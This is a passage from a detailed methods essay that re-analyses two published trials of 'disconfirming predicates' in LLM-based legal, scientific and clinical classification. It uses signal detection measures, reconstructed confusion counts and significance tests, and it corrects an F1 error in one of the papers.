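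Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of negatives that the classifier gets right. It needs only labels and doesn't depend on the mix of cases, but it still changes with the threshold. If the original classifier became so strict that it found only half of the hearsay, its balanced accuracy would fall from 0.80 to 0.73 with d′ unchanged.

### Measuring discrimination without a threshold

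If a classifier gives each text a score, a designer can plot H against F at every threshold to get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can recognise AI-written text, converts the AUROC to d′ by multiplying z(AUROC) by √2. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of 1.81, the same as for the original classifier above.

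Many language models return only a label. For these, Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, borrowed the Elo rating system from chess. Applied to hearsay, it would work like this:

1. Give every piece of evidence a rating of about 1000.
2. Pair the pieces at random and ask the model which of each pair is more clearly hearsay.
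3. Update both ratings: new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result). The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)). If both pieces start at exactly 1000, the winner moves to 1016 and the loser to 984.
4. Repeat with new pairs until the AUROC stops improving.
5. Calculate the AUROC as the share of all hearsay and non-hearsay combinations in which the hearsay has the higher rating.

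The AUROC levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds. For 100 pieces of evidence, that many rounds require 500 to 1,000 comparisons, while simple labels require 100 calls. More complex ways of choosing pairs did not consistently beat random pairing.

One result from Yoon and colleagues shows how much a bad threshold can hide a model's ability to discriminate. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, classified whether research abstracts supported certain claims. It found 97.6 percent of the supported claims, but only a third of its positive labels were right. Its reported scores imply a false positive rate of about 68 percent, a d′ of 1.5 and a c of −1.2. The tournament gave an AUROC of 0.852, which also converts to a d′ of about 1.5. The model could therefore separate the claims reasonably well, but its threshold for a positive label was far too low. Across the two models and two tasks, the d′ estimates from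 labels and from tournaments agree to within 0.1 in three of the four combinations and are 1.04 and 1.36 in the fourth. The tournament figures are slightly inflated because the paper reports the best round.

They also told the models that false positives were worse than false negatives. This didn't reliably raise precision, and on one task Llama's fell from 0.87 to 0.76. So a designer who uses "If in doubt, answer no" as a comparison for the disconfirming predicate should check that the instruction lowers the false positive rate.

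A tournament could test a disconfirming predicate by using two versions of the comparison prompt, one that asks the model to judge the predicate for both pieces before choosing and one that leaves it out. This doesn't work directly when a reasoner makes the decision, because a rule labels one case and can't rank two. An alternative is to run the whole classifier several times and use the share of positive labels as a score, but that score is coarse. When Dong and colleagues ran nine models twice, the models gave the same answer both times to between 93 and 100 percent of the questions, so most texts would probably score 0 or 1.

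### Swapping the question

Discrimination and threshold describe the classifier's errors but don't identify their cause. To test whether a model answers yes because the question mentions hearsay, a designer can also ask the opposite question, "Is this admissible?", about the same evidence. The law admits some hearsay and excludes some evidence for other reasons, so the prompt must define the terms, for example with "For this question, evidence is admissible exactly when it is not hearsay." Under that definition, a model that answers yes to both questions, or no to both, contradicts itself.

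If "no" to the second question counts as a hearsay label, each wording has its own value of c. Dong and colleagues use the same idea to separate a threshold on the evidence from a preference for an answer word. The average of the two values of c is the threshold for hearsay. Half of their difference is the lean towards "no", with negative numbers meaning a lean towards "yes". The invented values below assume that d′ stays the same.

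| | c, "Is this hearsay?" | c, "Is this admissible?" | Threshold for hearsay | Lean towards "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the disconfirming predicate | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
| With it, if the lean to yes is gone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With it, if the model is only stricter about hearsay | 0 | 0.76 | 0.38 | −0.38 |

Someone who asked only "Is this hearsay?" would see the same improvement in both of the last two rows. The swapped question distinguishes them, but it can't show whether the bias disappeared or an equal push towards "no" cancelled it. A plain instruction to say no when in doubt might therefore also produce the middle row. If it does, the designer can get the same benefit without the extra predicate.

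Separating reluctance to approve from a preference for the word "No" can change the diagnosis. All 16 models that Dong and colleagues tested this way seemed reluctant to approve an action under the normal wording. In four of them, this apparent reluctance was almost entirely a preference for the word "No", which they also showed when "No" meant approval.

The swapped question needs to be about as easy to understand as the original. Braun also asked "Do you disagree there is hearsay?", and GPT-4o's accuracy on the hearsay cases fell from 81 to 43 percent. Its d′ fell from 1.68 to −0.33, slightly worse than guessing. A preference for one answer would have changed c but not d′, so the model probably misread the question. Small changes in wording can have the same effect. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 78.5 percent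 of questions correctly when they used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5 percent when they used "not correct" or "not valid". As with predicates, a question without "not" is safer. A large difference in d′ between the wordings suggests that the comparison has failed.

A few contradictions may also be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. To account for this, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, collected ten replies to each question in 4,834 pairs, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" They removed pairs in which giving the same answer to both questions would not be a contradiction. They counted a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned toward yes or no across similar questions, and the errors went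 in the direction of that lean. The share of pairs counted ranged from 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These were general-knowledge questions, so the rates for hearsay could be quite different.

### One predicate, alone and beside its opposite

The most direct test of Sadowski and Chudziak's explanation leaves the final label aside and looks at a single predicate. The designer collects the model's answers to IsOutOfCourt under four conditions and compares them with a person's judgment of where the speaker made the statement:

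- IsOutOfCourt alone
- IsInCourt alone, in a separate call, with the answer reversed
- both predicates, with IsOutOfCourt first
- both predicates, with IsInCourt first

If the model tends to assert whatever the question names, it will sometimes answer yes to both IsOutOfCourt and its opposite when it judges them separately. If including the opposite predicate corrects this, the model should wrongly assert IsOutOfCourt less often when it judges both together, while still recognising statements made out of court.

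Comparing the two orders helps show what causes an improvement. If the classifier improves only when it answers IsInCourt first, the improvement comes from having answered the opposite question rather than from having read it.

Testing a single order can also give the wrong result. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of how models revise conclusions when given contrary evidence, found confirmation bias in nearly every combination of model and task. Further analysis traced an apparent exception, Gemma-4-MoE on one kind of task, to the order of the questions.

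A fifth condition would pair IsOutOfCourt with an irrelevant predicate of similar length, such as "the speaker was an adult". If the irrelevant predicate reduces false yeses as much as the disconfirming one does, the improvement comes from the longer list of questions, not from the disconfirming content.

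## The first trial: one legal task, six models

The claim that disconfirming predicates reduce confirmation bias comes from a trial that Sadowski and Chudziak published in 2025. It covered one legal task and six models, which newer models have since replaced. When the authors tried the method on newer models and more tasks, it lowered overall performance. The first trial reported only final labels, without scores for single predicates, and included no swapped question or irrelevant predicate for comparison. It can therefore show whether the labels improved but not why.

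### Six models and five kinds of prompt

The models labelled the hearsay cases in *LegalBench*. These cases were written by hand, draw on exercises in legal casebooks, and ignore the exceptions under which courts admit some hearsay.

Two of the six models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The others were GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic; and Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3, whose weights are public. Each model labelled every case under five conditions:

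- few-shot prompting, with four solved examples before the new case
- chain-of-thought prompting, with an instruction to think step by step and demonstrations of such reasoning
- structured decomposition without the paired predicates
- structured decomposition with them
- SD-Direct, in which the model chose the label itself

Comparing structured decomposition with and without the pairs isolates the effect of the added predicates. The few-shot and chain-of-thought baselines show whether the full method is worth using. Sadowski and Chudziak wrote the predicate definitions without help from lawyers, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

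### From printed rates to counts

The paper gives accuracy, precision, recall and F1 to three decimal places but no counts, so the counts below are reconstructed. For example, o1 with the paired predicates had a recall of 0.951 and a precision of 0.907. Those figures fit a test set with 41 pieces of hearsay and 53 other cases if o1 labelled 43 cases as hearsay and was right about 39 of them. It would then have classified 88 of the 94 cases correctly, which matches the reported accuracy of 0.936. The accuracy, precision and recall in all 30 rows of the results fit whole numbers in this way.

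The paper reports 95 test cases, but its results rule that out. Llama's accuracy without the pairs was 0.532, which is 50 out of 94. With 95 cases, 50 correct answers would give 0.526 and 51 would give 0.537. The mistake probably came from the benchmark. The trial cites the 2022 prototype of *LegalBench*, which lists 95 test cases, as does the task's web page, Hazy Research's *hearsay*. The 2023 *LegalBench* paper also reports 95, but the cases in its five categories add up to 94, of which 41 are hearsay. Zha and colleagues also used 94.

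The table shows each model's results without and then with the paired predicates. The d′ and c values are also calculated from the reconstructed counts, using the log-linear correction because two models had a recall of exactly 1 in one condition.

| Model | False positives (of 53) | True positives (of 41) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 18 → 4 | 38 → 39 | 1.79 → 2.94 | −0.49 → −0.09 |
| o3-mini | 6 → 7 | 27 → 32 | 1.57 → 1.84 | 0.39 → 0.17 |
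| GPT-4o mini | 31 → 6 | 39 → 23 | 1.35 → 1.32 | −0.88 → 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 → 13 | 41 → 29 | 1.33 → 1.21 | −1.60 → 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24 → 17 | 36 → 31 | 1.24 → 1.13 | −0.50 → −0.11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 → 35 | 40 → 41 | 1.59 → 1.85 | −1.01 → −1.33 |
| All six | 154 → 82 | 221 → 195 | | |

Across the six models, the pairs removed 72 false positives and lost 26 correct hearsay labels. Those totals combine very different results.

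### One model improved, and three mostly became stricter

With the pairs, o1 became better at telling hearsay from other evidence on these cases. It made 14 fewer false positives and found one more piece of hearsay. Its d′ rose from 1.79 to 2.94, or from about 1.9 to 3.1 without the correction. A stricter threshold can't explain this, even if the two groups have unequal variance, because a stricter classifier would have found less hearsay.

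GPT-4o mini made 25 fewer false positives, a bigger drop than o1's, but it also missed 16 more pieces of hearsay. Its d′ barely changed (it was about 1.4 both times without the correction), while c went from about −0.9 to 0.5, which means the model switched from labelling too much evidence as hearsay to labelling too little. Accuracy rose from 0.649 to 0.745, but F1 fell from 0.703 to 0.657. Precision rose from 0.557 to 0.793, which on its own would suggest that the method had worked very well.

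Like GPT-4o mini, Llama and DeepSeek had fewer false positives, more misses and a slightly lower d′. Telling all three models to answer no when in doubt might have had the same effect.

The result for o3-mini doesn't fit the theory, although the paper presents it as one of its two successes. With the pairs, o3-mini made one more false positive, and its score improved because it found five more pieces of hearsay. If the added predicates had worked by curbing a tendency to answer yes, the improvement should have appeared among the 53 cases that weren't hearsay.

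Claude was already labelling most of the evidence as hearsay, and with the pairs it labelled even more. Its d′ rose only because it correctly labelled the one piece of hearsay it had previously missed. If it had missed that piece again, its d′ would have fallen.

### The decomposition had created most of the false positives

A remedy for over-assertion looks more useful if the version it is compared with over-asserts badly. The reconstructed counts, totaled across all six models, show how much this affected the trial.

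| Condition | False positives (of 318) | True positives (of 246) | Correct labels (of 564) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 56 | 176 | 438 |
| Chain of thought | 49 | 168 | 437 |
| Structured decomposition without pairs | 154 | 221 | 385 |
| Structured decomposition with pairs | 82 | 195 | 431 |
| SD-Direct | 81 | 196 | 433 |

Under few-shot prompting, the models labelled 232 pieces of evidence as hearsay, and the correct total was 246. So as a group they did not lean towards yes on the ordinary question. Splitting the question into predicates nearly tripled the false positives, and adding the disconfirming predicates removed about three quarters of the increase. Keeping the few-shot prompt would have produced fewer false positives and slightly more correct labels overall.

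Only o1 clearly gained from the complete method. It found 39 pieces of hearsay with the paired predicates, compared with 25 with few-shot prompting, and made 4 false positives with each. The other five models together gave 364 correct labels with few-shot prompting and 343 with the pairs, mostly because Claude dropped from 75 to 59.

The SD-Direct totals nearly match those for structured decomposition with the pairs. Letting the model choose the label reduced false positives about as much as adding the pairs and leaving the decision to the reasoner. o1 was again an exception, with 12 false positives under SD-Direct and 4 with the pairs.

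Since the reasoner only applies the rule, the extra false positives must come from the model's own answers about entities and predicates. That is consistent with Sadowski and Chudziak's view that models tend to assert whatever predicate they are judging, but loose definitions would have the same effect. If ProvesTruth was defined too broadly, a model that applied the definition faithfully would mark the predicate true even when a party offers the evidence for another purpose. Scores for the individual predicates could have distinguished between these explanations.

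### Problems with the headline figures

The paper's abstract reports an F1 of 0.929 for o1 and 0.867 for o3-mini with the paired predicates. The first figure is correct. The second doesn't follow from the other numbers in its row, because a precision of 0.821 and a recall of 0.780 give:

F1 = 2 × 0.821 × 0.780 / (0.821 + 0.780) = 0.800

The row's accuracy of 0.830 is consistent with its precision and recall, so the mistake is almost certainly in the F1. The other 29 printed F1 scores match their rows. Correcting the F1 reduces o3-mini's advantage over few-shot prompting from 12.7 points to 6.0, and its advantage over SD-Direct from 8.3 points to 1.6.

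The two main gains are also measured against different baselines. The 12.7-point gain for o3-mini is over few-shot prompting, while the 14.5-point gain for o1 is over structured decomposition without the pairs. Sadowski and Chudziak describe both as gains over few-shot prompting. The table below compares both models against both baselines, using 0.800 for o3-mini.

| F1 gain with the paired predicates | o1 | o3-mini |
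|---|---|---|
| Over few-shot prompting | 21.5 points | 6.0 points |
| Over structured decomposition without pairs | 14.5 points | 7.0 points |

The comparison between o1's full method and SD-Direct contains a similar slip. The paper reports a difference of 11.2 percentage points, but 0.929 minus 0.835 is 9.4 points; 11.2 percent is the relative increase.

Two rows match other rows on all four measures. The results for o1 without the pairs match those for o3-mini under SD-Direct, and GPT-4o mini's few-shot results match Llama's with the pairs. This could be coincidence, since only so many results are possible with 94 cases, but someone may have copied a row by mistake. A copying error would matter most in the Llama row, because Llama accounts for 31 of the 72 false positives that the pairs removed. For the other five models combined, the pairs reduced false positives from 110 to 69 and true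 positives from 180 to 166.

### Confirmation bias and mental load as explanations

Sadowski and Chudziak take the results for o1 and o3-mini as confirmation that forcing an explicit choice between opposed predicates helps. They suggest that some models did less well because longer prompts are harder to handle. On this account, disconfirming predicates help every model in principle, but only strong reasoners can handle the longer prompts.

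Independent evidence suggests that models follow the option a question names. In the multiple-choice part of *FramingQA*, which has no hearsay questions, Kim and colleagues compared neutral questions with questions that favoured one option. The models were right 55 to 62 percent of the time when the question was neutral, 70 to 90 percent when it favoured the correct option, and 48 to 62 percent when it favoured a wrong one.

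The effect was smaller in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, which got 67 percent right when a question named the correct option and 61 percent when it named a wrong one. A closely related model, Llama 3.3 70B, produced the most false positives in the hearsay trial, labelling as hearsay 44 of the 53 cases that were not. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a six-point naming effect seems unlikely to explain so many errors.

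The types of case in the hearsay task also count against the explanation. Only 14 of the 53 cases that aren't hearsay concern statements made in court, but with the pairs GPT-4o mini made 25 fewer false positives and Llama made 31 fewer. At least 11 of the reduction for GPT-4o mini and 17 for Llama must therefore have come from cases that aren't hearsay for another reason, such as conduct that asserts nothing. A general reluctance to mark predicates true would explain this better than a corrected belief about where someone spoke. This argument assumes that the trial used only the courtroom pair, which the paper doesn't confirm, and other pairs could have addressed some of those cases. For o1 the drop was 14, which the in-court cases alone could account for, but the paper doesn't report results by category.

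Some evidence suggests that stronger reasoners cope better. The two reasoning models had the largest gains in d′, although o3-mini's was small. But both came from the same company, so their training or their familiarity with this kind of structured prompt could explain the result just as well. Claude is a clear counterexample. It had the highest F1 of the six under both baselines, few-shot prompting (0.782) and chain of thought (0.805), but it was the only model whose accuracy fell with the pairs added.

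Sadowski and Chudziak also sort the models into three tiers by how well they suit the method, with Llama and DeepSeek at the bottom. This ranking mixes the effect of the whole method with the effect of adding the pairs. Llama got 69 labels right with the complete method, compared with 73 with few-shot prompting, but adding the pairs to the decomposition raised its score from 50 to 69, the largest increase of any model. It did worst with the version that had fewer predicates, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that extra predicates overloaded it, unless its row with the pairs is a copying error.

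### What one run on 94 cases can show

Sadowski and Chudziak call their improvements significant but report no statistical test or margin of error. Such omissions are common. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16 percent of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. Each row of the trial's results also appears to come from a single run, because the results fit whole counts, and averages over several runs rarely would.

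According to Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), when two models answer the same N questions once each, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy of one of them. With 94 cases and an accuracy of 0.78, that is about 4.3 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for differences of roughly 8 points (eight cases) or more. Wang derived this rule of thumb mainly from comparisons between models, so it is only a rough guide to comparisons between prompts.

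By this standard, o1's gain of 15 correct labels and Llama's gain of 19 are well beyond chance, and GPT-4o mini's gain of 9 is borderline. The changes for o3-mini (4 more), DeepSeek (2 more) and Claude (3 fewer) are too small to interpret. Even a real gain in accuracy for Llama and GPT-4o mini could come from a change of threshold alone.

A paired test can be more exact. It counts the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven. The paper doesn't include the case-by-case answers the test requires, but the totals limit the possible results. In the arrangement of answers least favourable to the method, the pairs corrected 21 of o1's labels and made 6 others wrong, which gives a p-value of 0.006. Multiplied by six to allow for the number of models, this is still below the usual cutoff of 0.05. In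 the most favourable arrangement, the pairs corrected 5 of o3-mini's labels and made 1 other wrong, for a p-value of 0.22. The trial therefore provides good evidence of an improvement for o1 but can't establish one for o3-mini.

The size of o1's improvement is much less certain. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova show that the textbook margin of error is too narrow for small test sets. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which also works well when a rate is near 0 or 1. The Wilson interval for o1's false positive rate is 23 to 47 percent without the pairs and 3 to 18 percent with them, so the true reduction could be modest or very large.

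Repeated runs would have helped the trial detect smaller differences. Wang found that the variation between a model's answers to the same question is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions, and that averaging over repeated runs reduces the first kind. On a coding benchmark with 164 problems, averaging cut the smallest difference that a paired comparison could reliably detect from 8 points to between 2 and 4. With enough runs, the trial might have shown whether o3-mini's gain of about 4 points was real. But more runs of the same 94 cases could not show whether o1's improvement would carry over to tasks other than hearsay or to predicates written by someone else.

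## The second trial: three tasks, eleven newer models

In a follow-up published in January 2026, Sadowski and Chudziak examined whether o1's improvement would carry over to other tasks and models. They kept the hearsay task, added one task from science and one from medicine, and tested eleven models, none of which had been in the first trial. On average, the paired predicates made the classifier worse. When the reasoner made the decision, F1 fell from 79.8 to 74.8 percent.

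### Three tasks and six conditions

In the science task, called method application, a model decides whether an abstract describes applying a marked method to a marked problem. For example, an abstract that describes applying a parsing technique to sentence shortening is a positive case, while one that examines how two kinds of grammar are related is a negative case.

In the medical task, the model decides whether a claim about who may join a clinical trial follows from the entry criteria. For example, if the criteria exclude people with known claustrophobia, it follows that patients with an irrational fear of confined spaces cannot join.

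| Task | Positive cases | Negative cases | Paired predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 41 | 53 | IsOutOfCourt, IsInCourt |
| Method application | 52 | 42 | FunctionalConn, NoFunctionalConn |
| Clinical trial eligibility | 47 | 47 | FollowsFromPremise, StatementConflictsWithPremise |

Each task has 94 test cases because the hearsay set has only 94. Sadowski and Chudziak chose tasks in which a written rule settles the label. They also tried a task without such a rule, diagnosing respiratory infections from symptoms. Structured decomposition had an F1 of 0.145 on it, against 0.979 for few-shot prompting. The same symptoms can fit several diagnoses, so no combination of true and false predicates identifies the right one.

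The models were o3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano from OpenAI; Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Haiku from Anthropic; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google; and Qwen 3, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. All runs took place between 1 and 20 December 2025.

Four of the six conditions form a two-by-two design. Either the reasoner or the model chooses the label, and the model judges the predicates either with or without the opposed ones. The other two are the few-shot and chain-of-thought baselines. The two-by-two design can show whether the effect of the opposed predicates depends on whether the reasoner or the model chooses the label. The first trial couldn't show this because it had only one version in which the model chose.

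### Fewer right yeses as well as fewer wrong ones

The table gives averages, in percent, over the 33 combinations of model and task. The last column is an estimate based on accuracy and recall. Accuracy gives the number of correct labels, recall gives roughly how many of those are true positives, and the rest are true negatives.

| Condition | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate (estimated) |
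|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 78.4 | 85.3 | 69.0 | 75.2 | 12 |
| Chain of thought | 77.6 | 85.7 | 68.2 | 74.1 | 13 |
| Reasoner decides, no pairs | 80.0 | 79.4 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 25 |
| Reasoner decides, pairs | 77.4 | 81.2 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 19 |
| Model decides, no pairs | 73.6 | 77.7 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 24 |
| Model decides, pairs | 76.4 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 21 |

When the reasoner decided, the pairs removed about 80 false positives across the 3,102 labels in each condition, but they also removed about 160 correct positive labels. The models therefore lost about two correct labels for each false positive removed. This was about five times the rate in the first trial, where they lost 26 correct hearsay labels and produced 72 fewer false positives.

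The pairs removed about one positive label in seven, but precision rose by only 1.8 points. Removing positive labels at random would have lowered recall and left precision unchanged on average, so the pairs were not much more selective than random removal.

When the average rates are converted to d′ and c, d′ falls from about 1.7 to 1.5 and c rises from about −0.2 to 0.1. These figures are rough because they pool very different models and tasks, but they also suggest that the classifiers became stricter and somewhat worse at separating the cases. Accuracy fell too, by 2.6 points, so the loss isn't just a quirk of F1.

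After the same conversion, the method's advantage over few-shot prompting looks smaller than it does in F1. Without the pairs, structured decomposition beat few-shot prompting by 4.6 points of F1, but d′ was about 1.7 for both. Most of the gain seems to come from answering yes more often, which raises F1 when about half of the cases are positive. The F1 gain disappears when the pairs are added.

### Eligibility accounts for most of the fall

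When the reasoner made the decision, the pairs lowered F1 by 10.3 points on eligibility, 2.8 on hearsay and 2.1 on method application, so eligibility accounts for about two thirds of the overall fall. The table shows average F1 first without the pairs, then with them. Its values differ slightly from the figures above because of rounding.

| Task | Reasoner decides | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 75.9 → 73.2 | 75.2 → 74.3 |
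| Method application | 88.9 → 86.9 | 80.4 → 87.1 |
| Clinical trial eligibility | 74.4 → 64.1 | 54.5 → 56.1 |

The three largest losses were also on eligibility. GPT-5.2 fell from 76.7 to 50.7, Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 76.2 to 55.1, and DeepSeek v3.2 from 55.9 to 37.3.

The paper reports only F1 for individual models, but this is enough to narrow down GPT-5.2's counts. With 47 positive and 47 negative cases, its F1 of 50.7 with the pair is possible only if it found 17, 18 or 19 of the claims that follow from the criteria. Without the pair, it found at least 33. Answering yes to every claim would score 66.7 on this task, so F1 can fall sharply when a model becomes stricter. But GPT-5.2's total number of correct labels, positive and negative, also fell, from at least 66 to at most 61.

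F1 rose in 7 of the 33 combinations: four on method application, two on hearsay and one on eligibility. The biggest rise was for Claude 4.5 Haiku on hearsay, from 58.3 to 72.9. Without the pairs, the model scored below the 60.7 it would have got by calling everything hearsay. Its few-shot score was 74.4, so the pairs recovered most of the F1 it had lost through decomposition, as they had for several models in the first trial.

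Sadowski and Chudziak report a p-value of 0.001 for the overall fall in F1, from a paired t-test on the 33 changes. The test treats those changes as independent, but they aren't. All eleven models read the same 94 cases for each task, so one badly worded predicate could lower every model's score at once. Averaging each model's three changes before running the test gives eleven values, ten of them negative, and a p-value of about 0.006. The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance results from a few models.

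It is much less clear whether the fall would extend to other tasks. A test on the three task averages gives a p-value of about 0.2. When the tasks are tested separately, only the fall on eligibility is larger than chance could easily produce (p about 0.002). The p-values for hearsay and method application are about 0.28 and 0.14.

### What each pair could have corrected

On the eligibility task, the predicate FollowsFromPremise is almost the same as the question the classifier has to answer. The rule has three conditions, but two of them seem only to establish that there is a claim and a set of criteria. The pair therefore prompts the model for the label and then for the opposite label, without pointing it to any particular fact it might have overlooked.

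The opposite isn't exact either. The eligibility cases come from *NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023), for which experts wrote a true claim about a breast cancer trial and then rewrote it as an objectively false one of similar style and length. Every claim is labeled either entailment or contradiction. But a claim can neither follow from the criteria nor conflict with them, as the claim about the XIAP gene showed. A model that judges both predicates can judge both false, and the reasoner then returns no.

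Some true claims follow only with outside knowledge, which may explain why models missed them. In an example from Jullien and colleagues, the criteria require a score below 2 on the World Health Organization's scale of how well patients function, and a patient spends more than half of the waking day in a bed or chair. Someone who knows the scale will conclude that this patient can't take part. A model asked only whether the claim follows might reach the same conclusion. If it must also consider whether the claim conflicts with the criteria, it might decide that the criteria don't mention beds or chairs and answer false to both questions. Anyone with the recorded answers could test this conjecture by counting how many of the missed claims have two false answers.

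The software may also be a cause. The task's definitions file declares entailment and contradiction disjoint, so no claim can belong to both. Pellet, the reasoner in the second trial, applies the rule and also checks whether the recorded facts are consistent. If a true answer to StatementConflictsWithPremise classified the claim as a contradiction, a model that judged both predicates true would have produced an inconsistent record, and the label would then depend on how the program handled that error. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened.

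The labels are also open to dispute. When three volunteers relabelled 100 random test cases from the full dataset, which covers more than eligibility, they matched the official labels 85 percent of the time on average. If the same rate applied here, about 14 of the 94 labels would be debatable. Debatable labels affect the versions with and without the pair alike, but they make small differences between them harder to interpret.

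The pair had few errors left to correct on method application. The cases come from SciERC, a dataset of scientific abstracts. Its annotation guide, which appears in *Multi-Task Identification of Entities, Relations, and Coreference for Scientific Knowledge Graph Construction* (2018), defines "used for" and five other relations (feature of, type of, part of, comparison and conjunction). The rule's existing condition, NotExclRelation, rules out exactly those five. A model that judges it correctly has already rejected any case of those relations, so NoFunctionalConn could help only where that check had failed. Five models also scored above 93 percent without the pair. The small average loss on this task is therefore weak evidence of how disconfirming predicates would perform in a rule without exclusions.

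The hearsay pair also targeted few cases, since only 14 of the 53 negative cases in *LegalBench* concern statements made in court. Newer models seem to classify nearly all of these correctly without it. In the experiment by Zha and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 each classified nine of ten in-court cases correctly under the original rules. That figure is only a rough guide because those models used written rules rather than separate predicates, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was also in the second trial. If the trial's other models did about as well, IsInCourt could have corrected only one or two false positives per model, regardless of any change in confirmation bias.

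### When the model chose the label

Without the reasoner, the pairs raised average F1 from 70.1 to 72.5, and precision, recall and accuracy also rose. By the same kind of estimate as before, the models made about 50 fewer false positives and found about 35 more true positives, which is what a successful disconfirming predicate should achieve.

The paper's text obscures this result. Sadowski and Chudziak write that the harm from the pairs persisted without the reasoner, and they list eligibility among the tasks on which the version without pairs did better. But their figures for eligibility are 54.5 without the pairs and 56.1 with them, so the pairs helped slightly. The score fell only on hearsay, by less than one point.

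Still, the improvement is weak evidence for the method. Nearly two thirds of it comes from two results on method application, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 49.3 to 77.6 and DeepSeek v3.2 from 65.8 to 90.2. With the reasoner and no pairs, those models scored 94.4 and 93.3, so something had gone wrong when they chose the label themselves, and the pairs partly fixed it. The t-test that gave a p-value of 0.001 for the fall gives about 0.09 for this rise. Even with the pairs, letting the model choose the label gave a lower F1 than few-shot prompting.

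The reasoner made a larger difference. Without the pairs, F1 was 9.7 points higher when the reasoner decided (p = 0.001). The gap was 19.9 points on eligibility, 8.5 on method application and less than one on hearsay. With the pairs, the average gap shrank to 2.3 points. The reasoner was still 8 points ahead on eligibility but slightly behind on the other two tasks.

Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that errors in the predicates compound when the model also has to combine the predicates, and that the reasoner corrects or limits those errors. But the reasoner can't correct a wrong predicate, though it can stop the model from overriding its own answers.

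On the eligibility task, the models seem to have often chosen labels that contradicted their own predicate answers. The label there should repeat the answer to FollowsFromPremise, so a model that copied its own answer would have scored about the same with or without the reasoner. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 55.9 with the reasoner, which requires finding at least 19 of the 47 claims that follow. When it chose the label itself, it scored 8.2, so it found at most four. If it answered the predicates the same way both times, it rejected at least 15 claims that it had just judged to follow from the criteria. The paper doesn't explain why, but the final request may have set a stricter standard than the predicate's definition.

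The same extra predicates lowered F1 when the reasoner chose the label and raised it when the model did. A model choosing the label can use the disconfirming answer, but the printed rules don't include it. Adding a veto to the same trial might have shown whether the reasoner was discarding useful information in the disconfirming answers.

### The authors' two explanations

Sadowski and Chudziak think two things probably contributed to the reversal. Confirmation bias may be less common in current models, which would leave the pairs less to correct, and judging more predicates may add to the model's load and introduce errors. The researchers did not measure the bias or the load.

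A decline in bias can't by itself explain why F1 fell. If the bias had vanished completely, the pairs would have had nothing to fix, and F1 would have stayed the same.

The trial's figures also give little sign that models had stopped answering yes too readily when judging predicates. Splitting the question into predicates roughly doubled the estimated false positive rate, from 12 percent with few-shot prompting to 25 percent. In the first trial, splitting nearly tripled the rate. As before, the cause could be loose definitions rather than bias, but the problem the pairs were meant to solve remained.

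The load explanation fits the pattern of errors better. A single careless "false" blocks a correct label, but a careless "true" produces a false positive only when every other condition holds. Extra carelessness would therefore block many correct labels. It would also block some wrong ones, so false positives could fall at the same time.

The load of answering a longer list of questions doesn't explain which models lost the most F1, though. In each of the three families with models of different sizes, the largest model lost more F1 than the smallest, whereas load should affect smaller models first.

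| Family | Largest model, average change | Smallest model, average change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | GPT-5.2: −8.4 points | GPT-5 Nano: −5.5 points |
| Anthropic's Claude 4.5 | Sonnet: −9.5 points | Haiku: +5.2 points |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | Pro: −4.7 points | Flash: −1.5 points |

Three comparisons could come out this way by chance, but they run against the first paper's suggestion that strong reasoners handle the extra predicates best. The theory could still be right if the smaller models were more biased and so gained something that offset the load, but this explanation depends on two quantities that nobody measured.

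A general push towards "no" would also produce more misses and fewer false positives. The answers to individual predicates could help distinguish these explanations. If load is the cause, models should make more mistakes on every predicate, including ones unrelated to the pair, such as whether the evidence contains a statement at all. If the third option of "neither" is the cause, the new mistakes should be concentrated in FollowsFromPremise. The software stores every answer with a written justification, so the trial generated the data for this comparison, but the paper reports only final labels.

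### Comparing the two trials

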